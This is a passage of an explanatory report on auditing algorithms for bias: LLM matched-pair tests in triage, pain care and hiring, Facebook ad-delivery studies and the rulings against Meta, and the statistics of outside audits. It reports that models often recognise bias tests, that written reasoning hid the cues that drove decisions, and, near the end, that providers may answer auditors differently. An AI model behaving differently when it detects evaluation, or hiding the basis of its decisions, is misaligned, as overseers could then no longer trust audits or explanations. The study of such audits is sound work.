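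Six scenarios described violence in progress, and in those the signal moved the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels. In the other nine, where the right priority was less clear, the average was 0.207. These averages ignore direction, which varied from one scenario to the next:

- A Muslim name or Islamic dress raised the priority of a report about a bag abandoned in the subway, by 0.39 levels in English and 0.23 in Mandarin.
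- The same kind of signal lowered the priority of a man loitering near a monument, by 0.23 and 0.26 levels. A few models produced most of this result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2.00 in Mandarin.
- When a caller said that the man who had followed them home was Black, the priority fell by 0.22 levels in English, the opposite of what a stereotype of Black men as dangerous would predict.

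The effects differed in size between languages. Gender changed the priority by an average of 0.079 levels in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while race changed it by 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. An agency that tested a model only in English would have underestimated the effect of gender on calls in Mandarin.

The race scenarios are not fully matched, because the neutral version contains no description of the suspect. A third version with a white man would help show whether the models responded to race or simply to the presence of a description. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a blue jacket, would show how much any small edit can change the result for an ambiguous call. The test was also too small to reliably detect differences below 0.74 standard deviations for a single model, scenario and language. Conventionally, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

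### Pain treatment

American doctors have tended to give Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than white patients, and language models could learn this from medical texts. An earlier audit had found differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews tested newer models by presenting each case with eight patients, a man and a woman of each of four races, and comparing the models' answers for the white man with those for the other seven. They signalled race with a label or a name. Their first study gave six cases to four models. The second covered 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off, and added 50 cases written by a clinician.

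None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests across the whole study. This null result is strong for pain scores, because on the clinician's cases the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. When the researchers corrected separately within each configuration, six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients. The largest were 0.17 points in pain scores and 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

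The evidence on opioids is weaker. With only six cases, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the clinician's cases, 9 of the 17 configurations tested offered the white man an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often. In all 50 cases, the clinician's reference answer was to offer a low dose, so the study could not test whether models are more likely to refuse some groups when refusal is the right answer.

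The first study also found a pattern that probably depended on a single name. When only names signalled identity, Google's Gemma 3 gave every other group slightly higher pain scores than white men. The study used two white male names, and the other groups averaged 0.133 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.010 more than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the researchers could have reported that the model rated everyone else's pain as more severe. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

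### What names and labels convey

Using several names for each group reduces the risk that one odd name will decide the result, but it doesn't separate race from other things that names suggest, such as age and social class. If most of the typically Black names on a list also suggest a poorer background, adding more such names will not show whether the model is responding to race or to class.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as demographic signals. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of race gave clearly opposite results. If the direction most signals showed is taken as correct, an audit using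 one signal would have got it wrong 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent for gender. However, the majority could itself be wrong, and names rarely differed from it.

Names were a weak signal of race, though. GPT-5.2 identified only 9 to 36 per cent of users with typically Black first names as Black, depending on the list of names, far below the rates in Gaebler and colleagues' check, which also used surnames. A finding of no disparity may therefore mean only that the model did not infer a race from the name, so auditors should run a similar check whenever they report one.

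An explicit racial label is clearer than a name, but developers train models to be careful about race, and a label may prompt that caution. The pain audit slightly supports this. Models tended to give Black patients higher pain scores than white ones in 15 of 17 configurations with labels and 12 of 17 with names, typically by a few hundredths of a point. However, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found stronger bias from highly explicit cues than from subtler ones. Auditors can't assume that labels hide bias, and would do better to test both labels and names.

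### Short prompts, new versions and null results

Models can often recognise a matched-pair test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models ranked the four candidates equal every time, and 89 per cent of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. Both responses were just as common when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a concealed preference. When the researchers also varied the candidates' qualifications, the models gave this description only 2 per cent of the time, and the rankings became informative.

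Short prompts also leave out much of what a model would see in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These disappeared when the researchers asked the three models to give their reasoning before deciding. A gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

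Karvonen and Marks also tried a version of the college test from Judge Lin's hypothetical. They added alumni network memberships to anonymous CVs, and the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The result shows that an auditor can detect a system's response to a college without seeing any code, though it is not evidence about Workday's software, which the researchers did not test. The colleges may differ in prestige as well as race, so the researchers supported their interpretation with a separate experiment that altered the models' internals.

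Reading a model's explanations would not have revealed these biases. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signal of race or gender differed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Results vary with the context and the model, so a finding of no disparity applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. In the pain audit, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the white man ranged from 6 to 93 per cent across models. Even two copies of the same Gemma model differed by about 25 percentage points. One ran in compressed form on the researchers' computer, and the other ran at higher precision through an online provider, with different software and a different prompt format. A hospital that changes its provider could therefore alter patients' treatment substantially while keeping the same model, and it would need to repeat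 the audit to find out whether the change affected every group equally.

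## Auditing platforms that choose what each person sees

An auditor who sends a language model two copies of a CV under different names can repeat the test enough times to rule out chance as the cause of any difference. Repeating the test works less well on a social media feed, a search page or an advertising system, because what people see there depends on what they have clicked on before, what others are posting or paying for, and when the page loads. Two accounts that differ only in sex may receive different advertisements because an advertiser's budget ran out between the two visits.

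When an employer buys a job advertisement, it tells the platform who may see it. Each time one of those people opens the site, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. It weighs each bid together with a prediction of how relevant the advertisement will be. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, set out four reasons why an advertisement might reach mostly men:

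- The advertiser chose an audience with more men in it.
- The platform's algorithm predicted that men were a better match or more likely to respond.
- The advertiser asked for clicks or applications instead of the widest possible audience, and men click more on that kind of advertisement.
- More men were online at the time, or other advertisers were paying more to reach women.

To show that the platform's algorithm is responsible, an auditor has to rule out the other explanations.

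### Five ways to audit a platform

Sandvig and colleagues sketched five audit designs in 2014. The most direct is a code audit, in which researchers read the platform's ranking code. Publishing the code would help spammers as well as researchers, so Reddit keeps secret the part that protects its voting system. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has proposed that companies deposit their code with trusted experts instead. Even those experts might find little, because ranking code is unlikely to mention race and may discriminate only when it runs on particular data.

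In a user survey, researchers ask people what the platform showed them. This doesn't require access to the code, disturb the platform or break its terms of service. But people misremember, and Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which up to half of self-reports were wrong. Saved pages or a browser extension would solve that problem, though people may not want to share searches about their health or money. Establishing a cause would still be hard. If poorer users receive worse search results, the reason could be their income, their location or what they searched for last week.

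In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many requests and records the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 film sub-genres on Netflix. The method suits public information, but it reveals little about how a platform treats people with different histories, and platforms' terms often forbid automated requests.

Test accounts, or "sock puppets", are the closest equivalent to the matched-pair test. The researcher writes programs that pose as users and differ in one trait. This can be a trait people are reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status. The researcher controls everything about these accounts, but they lack the years of activity that shape a real person's feed. They also give the platform false data, and enough of it could change the system under test.

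Sandvig and colleagues thought the most promising design was to recruit people, paid or unpaid, to carry out set tasks and send in the results. They expected this to carry less legal risk than using programs, because platforms allow people to search from ordinary accounts. But it costs more, and recruits who pretend to be someone else also give the platform false data.

### Buying advertisements to see who receives them

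A researcher who buys advertisements needs no fake accounts or recruits, because the platform tells every advertiser how many people their advertisement reached and gives some information about those people. Earlier researchers had studied advertising from the user's side. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Amit Datta and colleagues later found that Google showed accounts registered as female fewer advertisements related to high-paying jobs. As Imana and colleagues point out, neither study could separate the effect of Google's algorithm from the effect of advertisers' choices.

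In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) audited Facebook by buying advertisements. In this kind of experiment, the auditor runs several advertisements at the same time with the same targeting and budget, varying only the job advertised. The advertisements compete for the same people against the same rivals, so neither the time of day nor the competition should favour one over another. Any large difference between their audiences must come from how the platform responds to the advertisement itself.

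Facebook delivered advertisements for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences skewed by gender and race, although the researchers who placed them had targeted a balanced audience. The size of the budget also affected who saw an advertisement. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, for example, an advertiser with a small budget will reach a higher proportion of men, even if no one intends it.

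This showed that Facebook's algorithm contributed to the skew, but not that the skew was unjustified. Facebook could still argue that more of the men in the audience were qualified to be lumberjacks. US employment law allows some preferences based on what a job requires, so this argument matters in court, although it is unclear whether that law covers advertising platforms.

### Separating skew from qualifications

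Imana and colleagues answered the objection by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but most Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. A platform that considered only qualifications would therefore show both advertisements to about the same proportion of women. If its algorithm had learned from past behaviour that men respond to one company and women to the other, the proportions would differ.

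In February 2021 the researchers advertised real vacancies on Facebook and LinkedIn, using neutral wording and pictures and spending up to $50 on each advertisement. They built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records. Facebook reports the sex of the people an advertisement reaches, but LinkedIn reports only their county. The researchers therefore uploaded only men from half the state's counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their sex. They ran each pair of advertisements three times on each platform, with a different audience each time.

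| Job | Employer with more men in its workforce or industry | Employer with more women | Facebook runs with a significant skew | LinkedIn runs with a significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the skew matched the existing workforce every time. The one significant result on LinkedIn went in the opposite direction and only just passed the significance threshold. With nine tests, there is a 37 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if the platform treats both sexes alike.

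The Facebook result is strong. The z-test assumes that each view is independent, and only Facebook knows how often the same person saw an advertisement. But in the sales runs z was 11 or more, so each viewer would have to have seen the advertisement about 30 times before the result stopped being significant.

The LinkedIn result is less conclusive than "no skew" suggests. In one run, women were 49 per cent of the identifiable viewers for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart. The z-score for this difference is about 1.6, and the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from 1 point in the unexpected direction to 12 points in the expected direction. LinkedIn also withholds the location when only one or two people in a county see an advertisement. In the runs for which the researchers published a breakdown, this left the viewer's sex unknown for between 31 and 44 per cent of views.

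The pairs are open to some criticism. The figure of 98 per cent male for Domino's drivers comes from a British pay report, but the advertisements ran in North Carolina. Men and women may also differ in which of the two companies they prefer to work for, and an algorithm that predicts clicks would detect this. Imana and colleagues would reply that such preferences are not qualifications, which is fair under their reading of the law, but it means the test can't show how much of the skew reflects what users want.

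Imana and colleagues also examined how the employer's choice of setting affected the result. In the main test, they asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, as most employers probably would. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps became smaller but remained significant in seven of nine runs. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by changing this setting, but can't rely on it to remove the skew entirely. They conclude that Facebook is responsible for what remains.

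### From a test of Facebook to two rulings

Global Witness, a British campaign group, found a similar skew in Facebook's UK job advertisements in 2021 and complained to the country's equality and data protection regulators. Facebook responded that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in".

Global Witness then tested other countries. It specified only that viewers be adults who lived in, or had recently been in, the country concerned, according to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It used a setting that directs advertisements to the people Facebook considers most likely to click. In France and the Netherlands, the advertisements ran for two days at a time between February and April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

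Ekklesia reported that, across six countries, men made up 90.9 per cent of the people who saw an advertisement for a mechanic, and women made up 78.6 per cent of those who saw one for a preschool teacher. In the Netherlands, women were 97 per cent of the audience for a receptionist's job, and men were 79 per cent of the audience for a chef's. Facebook showed an advertisement for a psychologist mostly to women in Europe, but in India women were only 39 per cent of the people who saw it.

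Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Global Witness that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. But Global Witness's ads had not been targeted by gender, so this rule could not have prevented the skew that Global Witness found.

The test was simpler than the one Imana and colleagues ran. It compared mechanics with preschool teachers, so it could not separate bias in the algorithm from differences in qualifications or interest. That limitation did not defeat the complaint that Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, made to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Dutch equal treatment cases, complainants need only produce enough evidence for a presumption of discrimination, which the other side must then rebut.

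The Institute ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary on 18 February 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, summarises the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute held that showing people job advertisements is a service, so equal treatment law applies. It found that Global Witness's research established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also held that Meta must monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and act against it, and that Meta had not shown it was doing so.

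Meta could have tried to rebut the presumption with its own records, which the complainants could not see. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the company acknowledged that its algorithm can use gender but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The complainants therefore won without access to the code. The burden of proof gave Meta a reason to produce its records, which a black-box audit alone cannot do.

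The complainants did not win on every point. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that the tests had also shown differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Throughout the case, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements indirectly discriminates by treating users differently because of their gender. It recommended that Meta make the advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to act. Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

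Neither body can compel Meta to comply, because the Dutch Institute issues opinions and the French regulator made recommendations. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, nine months after the French deadline, Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent, but the article mentions no change to how Facebook delivers job advertisements in either country.

### The US settlement over housing advertisements

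Three years earlier, US authorities had obtained a commitment to change the delivery algorithm, but only for housing. ProPublica had reported from 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race, age or sex. After lawsuits, Facebook agreed to limit the targeting options for housing, job and credit advertisements. Imana and colleagues still found the skew when they ran their test after those limits took effect.

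In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at the same time. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under that law. It also agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. Finally, it agreed to reduce differences by sex, race and ethnicity between the people an advertiser targets and the people who see the ad.

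Meta built the Variance Reduction System to do this. Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, the system compares them with everyone eligible to see it. If the two groups differ in sex or estimated race, it adjusts the advertisement's chances of winning later auctions. In January 2023 the department and Meta agreed on targets for the end of that year. The difference by sex was to be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the housing advertisements covered, and the difference by estimated race or ethnicity no more than 10 per cent for 81 per cent. An outside reviewer would check the results.

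These targets measure the composition of the audience, not its size. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advertisement that would otherwise reach 700 men and 300 women. A platform could remove the disparity by showing it to 400 fewer men, without showing it to any more women. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of people reached in each group as well as the difference between them.

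The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta has since been free to decide whether to keep the system.

The settlement did not cover job advertisements or users outside the United States. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking, an American group that represents women truck drivers, filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The group alleged that Facebook's algorithm steers job advertisements away from women and older people, according to Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), an announcement by the group's lawyers.

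### Legal barriers and rights of access

When Sandvig and colleagues compared audit designs in 2014, their main worry was that breaking a website's terms of service could count as unauthorised use of a computer, a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They also cited Andrew Auernheimer, who had received a prison sentence of about three and a half years after collecting data from a public AT&T website. An appeals court had overturned his conviction the month before they presented their paper, but only because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state.

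The criminal risk has since fallen. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the law, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal court in Washington held that merely violating a website's terms is not a crime under it. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to access.

Platforms can still sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not break the anti-hacking law, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A platform can also close a researcher's account. Facebook did this in 2021 to researchers at New York University whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting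 users' privacy, although the volunteers had agreed to take part.

Platforms have also closed some official channels. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts. Meta offers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but decides what data it contains.

Auditors can still buy advertisements without special permission, though this is slow and fairly expensive. The test by Imana and colleagues took several months to prepare and cost almost $5,000. They suggested that platforms give auditors a discount and more detailed statistics, but acknowledged that advertisers might pose as auditors to get them. Even with a larger budget, they could not have checked whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of seeing a job, because that requires users' profiles and browsing records.

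The European Union's Digital Services Act could give researchers such records. For platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, it creates two rights of access for research into systemic risks, which include discrimination. Qualifying researchers may collect data that is public on the platform. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, security arrangements and need for the data before ordering the platform to provide it. The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, almost three years after the Act came into force.

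The first enforcement actions concerned researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request this data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Public data would not have settled the dispute over job advertisements, because only Facebook's internal records show whom it considered for each ad and why it chose some people and not others.

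## How far an outside audit can be trusted

An outside auditor sees only part of what a system does and has to judge the whole system from that part. The judgement can be wrong because the auditor has too little data or incomplete data, or because the provider (the company that answers the auditor's queries) treats the auditor differently from its other users. Auditors can use statistics to estimate the risk of error from a small sample. Deception by the provider is harder to deal with, and most defences against it are still research prototypes.

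### The audit as a test of a claim

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject a starting claim. In a hiring audit, that claim might be that a tool's selection rates for Black and white applicants differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The evidence is a set of test applications and the tool's response to each. The auditor also needs a rule for reaching a verdict from the evidence, and an assumption about how the test applications relate to real applicants. Without that assumption, the verdict applies only to the cases tested.

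An auditor can find a breach where there is none (a false positive), which harms the vendor, or miss a real one (a false negative), which harms the applicants. For a given amount of evidence, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common.

The starting assumption determines who has to prove the case. Suppose an auditor tests 1,570 applicants from each group and measures a gap of 6 points. With selection rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 2.5 to 9.5 points. The auditor therefore can't show whether the gap exceeds 5 points, and the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance but fails if the auditor presumes a breach.

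Cen and Alur point out that when a provider is presumed compliant, it has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because weak evidence is not enough to overturn the presumption. Presuming a breach instead encourages the provider to share data generously. The Dutch case against Meta combined the two presumptions, because the burden of proof moved from the complainants to the company.

A test that presumes compliance can reject that presumption but not confirm it, so "no statistically significant disparity" does not mean that a tool is fair. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) favours reporting the range of plausible values for the disparity instead of a pass or a fail. A regulator could then declare a breach only if the whole range lay above the legal limit. This is the better practice because readers can see how strong the evidence is and apply a different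 limit if they disagree with the regulator's.

Repeating an audit every year raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many groups at once does. Cen and Alur add that reusing data across audits undermines the usual statistical guarantees, so a long-running audit needs a supply of new cases.

### How many cases an audit needs

Before collecting data, an auditor can calculate how many cases the test requires. Write *q* for the typical selection rate and *d* for the smallest gap worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

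n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2q(1 − q) ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level. The 0.842 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning the auditor would miss a real gap of size *d* one time in five. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points near a 50 per cent selection rate, the auditor needs about 1,570 cases in each group (7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025), or 3,140 altogether.

Smaller gaps take many more cases to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 390 cases per group, and detecting a gap of 2.5 points takes about 6,280. The cases also have to be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one CV do not count as a thousand cases.

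Matched pairs can considerably reduce the number of tests an audit needs, although they measure only the effect of the signal that differs within each pair. If a tool gives different answers in 10 per cent of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect an effect of 5 percentage points.

An audit needs many more cases if it tests combinations of attributes. Forty combinations of sex, ethnicity and age band would require 62,800 cases at 1,570 each. If the auditor compares 39 of these groups with the fortieth and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, each comparison needs a stricter threshold, which raises the requirement to about 3,300 cases per group, or 132,000 in total. Small groups are also hard to audit from real records. If one combination accounts for one applicant in 200, an auditor would have to go through 314,000 applications to find 1,570 from that group.

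### What the auditor receives

The formula assumes complete and accurate data. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tests what happens when an auditor's data fall short of that, using simulated audits of two models. One predicted whether people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, using records of 25,835 people. The other predicted whether people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance, using 221,702 records. The researchers trained each model on 70 per cent of the records and kept the rest for auditing. They measured the racial disparity with all the audit data, then degraded the data and measured it again. They did this for 100 random divisions of the records.

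They compared three levels of access, each of which has a real precedent:

- **Aggregated statistics.** The auditor receives counts of right and wrong predictions for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts when it examined the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and they still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
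- **Individual records with the model's outputs.** ProPublica had this kind of data on COMPAS.
- **Individual records without the outputs.** The auditor trains a copy of the model and audits the copy. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net did something similar with a welfare fraud model, using invented profiles.

Aggregated statistics were the most reliable, even when the researchers anonymised them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. With the full audit sample and a moderate amount of noise, every estimate fell within the 95 per cent range from the undegraded audit. With very heavy noise, between 63 and 99 per cent did. Noise distorts results from small samples more, because the same random error is larger relative to a low count.

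Individual records gave worse results when they were few or incomplete. The table shows the share of estimates that fell within the undegraded audit's range, across both models and at low and high disparity.

| What the auditor receives | Records with outputs | Records without outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the audit sample | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| 3% of the audit sample | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | Under 1% to 65% |
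| 20% of key values missing for that group | Under 1% to 24% | Under 1% to 64% |
| Synthetic records | Under 1% to 7% | Under 1% to 8% |

An estimate outside the range can still lead to the right verdict. Zaccour and colleagues found that serious misreadings were very unlikely with complete data and a reasonable sample, but that small samples were riskier. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 points, more than 10 per cent of estimates from samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong racial group as disadvantaged. For samples of 500, the figure was 25 per cent. Ordinary sampling error should produce only about 1 and 5 per cent respectively, so the researchers' repeated resampling probably inflates these figures.

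To protect privacy, some organisations offer synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble the real data. In the simulation, these records consistently made disparities look smaller. One generator, PrivBayes, made groups look nearly equal whether the real disparity was large or small. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using synthetic data in place of real data for fairness audits. The finding also matters to regulators, because a company could appear cooperative by sharing a large, detailed synthetic dataset that hides the disparities an auditor is looking for.

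Missing inputs can also mislead an auditor who has to run the records through the model. Removing two or three of the least important inputs was enough to make the results unreliable for the insurance model, compared with five to seven for the parole model. Where the disparity was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. An outside auditor without a list of the model's inputs may not know that any are missing.

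The copied models worked about as well as the originals for the same number of audit records. But the auditor also needs records to train the copy, so getting reliable results for the parole model took about 160 per cent more data. The auditor also has to know the model's type and settings. Zaccour and colleagues gave their simulated auditor this knowledge, along with everyone's race and true outcome, so their results are close to a best case.

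### Choosing queries and stopping early

An auditor who can query the system directly may need fewer cases than the sample-size formula suggests. One way is active auditing, in which the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next query. Hartmann and colleagues built a method of this kind, BAFA, for language models that score texts. It works in a loop:

1. The auditor queries the system on a small, varied set of texts.
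2. The auditor trains two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the answers so far. One has the largest disparity consistent with those answers, and the other the smallest.
3. The true disparity should lie between the two.
4. The auditor next queries the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, because those answers will do most to narrow the range.

The researchers measured the difference between two groups in the area under the curve, which reflects how well a system ranks cases within each group. Over 20 runs, they counted the queries needed to bring the average error below a target.

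| System and target error | BAFA | Random sampling balanced by group |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector, 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector, 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini identifying occupations from biographies, 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini identifying occupations from biographies, 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row came under favourable conditions. The researchers had deliberately trained the hate speech detector to be biased, with a disparity of about 0.14, and the stand-ins resembled it. The figure of 5,956 is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from 1,268 to 7,652. On GPT-4.1-mini, a more realistic test, the saving was about fivefold for the stricter target and small for the looser one. For the first 100 or so queries, BAFA did worse than random sampling. The disparities in GPT-4.1-mini were only 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02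 could hide the smallest.

BAFA also needs texts with known correct answers and group labels, and a system that returns scores as well as decisions. It lets the auditor make fewer queries, but the stand-ins must be trained repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing time. When the stand-ins differ greatly from the audited system, as with GPT-4.1-mini, the range they produce is only a rough guide, with no guarantee of accuracy.

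*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents ALeBi, an auditing method that can handle more than two groups. In each query, the auditor submits one person from every group and asks which of them the model treats more favourably. The auditor keeps a set of possible patterns of favouritism, asks only about comparisons on which the remaining patterns disagree, and discards the patterns that the answers contradict. Because the provider reveals comparisons instead of individual predictions, the auditor learns less about how to copy the model, which could make providers more willing to allow an audit. However, the auditor has to assume that the model belongs to a known family, and for some families choosing queries carefully is no better than choosing them at random.

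Sequential testing also saves queries, by letting the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An auditor can't run an ordinary significance test after every answer and stop at the first significant result, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) instead compares two explanations after every query: the best-fitting one in which the gap exceeds the permitted limit, and the best-fitting one in which it does not. The auditor declares a breach once the data are 16 times more likely under the first explanation, and compliance once they are 4.75 times more likely under the second. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

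They tried this on models that predict whether people earn over $50,000, using two sets of US census data, Adult and ACS. The permitted gap between men and women was 5 points. Each row covers two models, with 20 runs for each.

| Data and measure | True gaps (points) | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 and 17.1 | 191 and 215 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
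| ACS, selection rate | 9.2 and 8.9 | 2,349 and 2,412 | 75% and 70% | 25% and 30% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 and 8.2 | 2,751 and 2,492 | 20% and 30% | 80% and 70% |
| ACS, true positive rate | 2.0 and 0.9 | 2,711 and 1,257 | 70% and 90% | 30% and 0% |

The auditor quickly detected gaps far above the limit but often reached no verdict on gaps close to it. Its only wrong verdicts were in the last row, where it declared a breach by mistake in 10 per cent of the runs for one model. A fixed test using up to 4,000 queries was right in at least 95 per cent of runs for every model.

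The saving on the Adult data is smaller than it looks, because a fixed test designed for a 17-point gap would also have needed only a few hundred queries. The main advantage of a sequential test is that the auditor does not have to guess the size of the gap beforehand. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use thresholds of 16 and 4.75, which are working rules borrowed from a simpler test, and do not claim that the thresholds hold the error rates to exact levels. A regulator that wanted to impose penalties based on this test would need a version with proven error rates.

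Seeing the model's raw scores as well as its decisions sometimes helped. For selection rates on the ACS data, it cut the average number of queries from about 2,400 to about 700. For true positive rates on the same data, the auditor usually reached a verdict from decisions alone but mostly failed to reach one with the raw scores. Strictly speaking, testing for a gap in average scores also answers a different question from testing for a gap in decisions.

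### When the provider recognises the audit

All these methods rely on the provider giving the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. A provider that recognises an audit may answer it differently, and in a small test a few altered answers can turn a fail into a pass. For example, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had removed scam advertisements that Japanese regulators' searches would find, instead of screening advertisers systematically.

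The simplest defence against special treatment for auditors is to make audit queries resemble normal use. Imana and colleagues did this by advertising real vacancies, as any employer could. If a provider can't tell auditors from customers, it can't treat auditors better without treating customers better too. But auditors can rarely be sure they will go unnoticed, especially when they submit sets of near-identical CVs. Realistic cases are harder to obtain because patient records and job applications are private and legally protected.

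An auditor who has to use an official channel can send some of the same cases through the public service and compare the answers. If the provider had altered 3 per cent of its official answers at random, five checks would have a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one altered answer, and 50 checks would have a 78 per cent chance. The auditor would need to rule out innocent causes of a mismatch, such as an update to the model or random variation in its answers.

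#### Pooling audits across organisations

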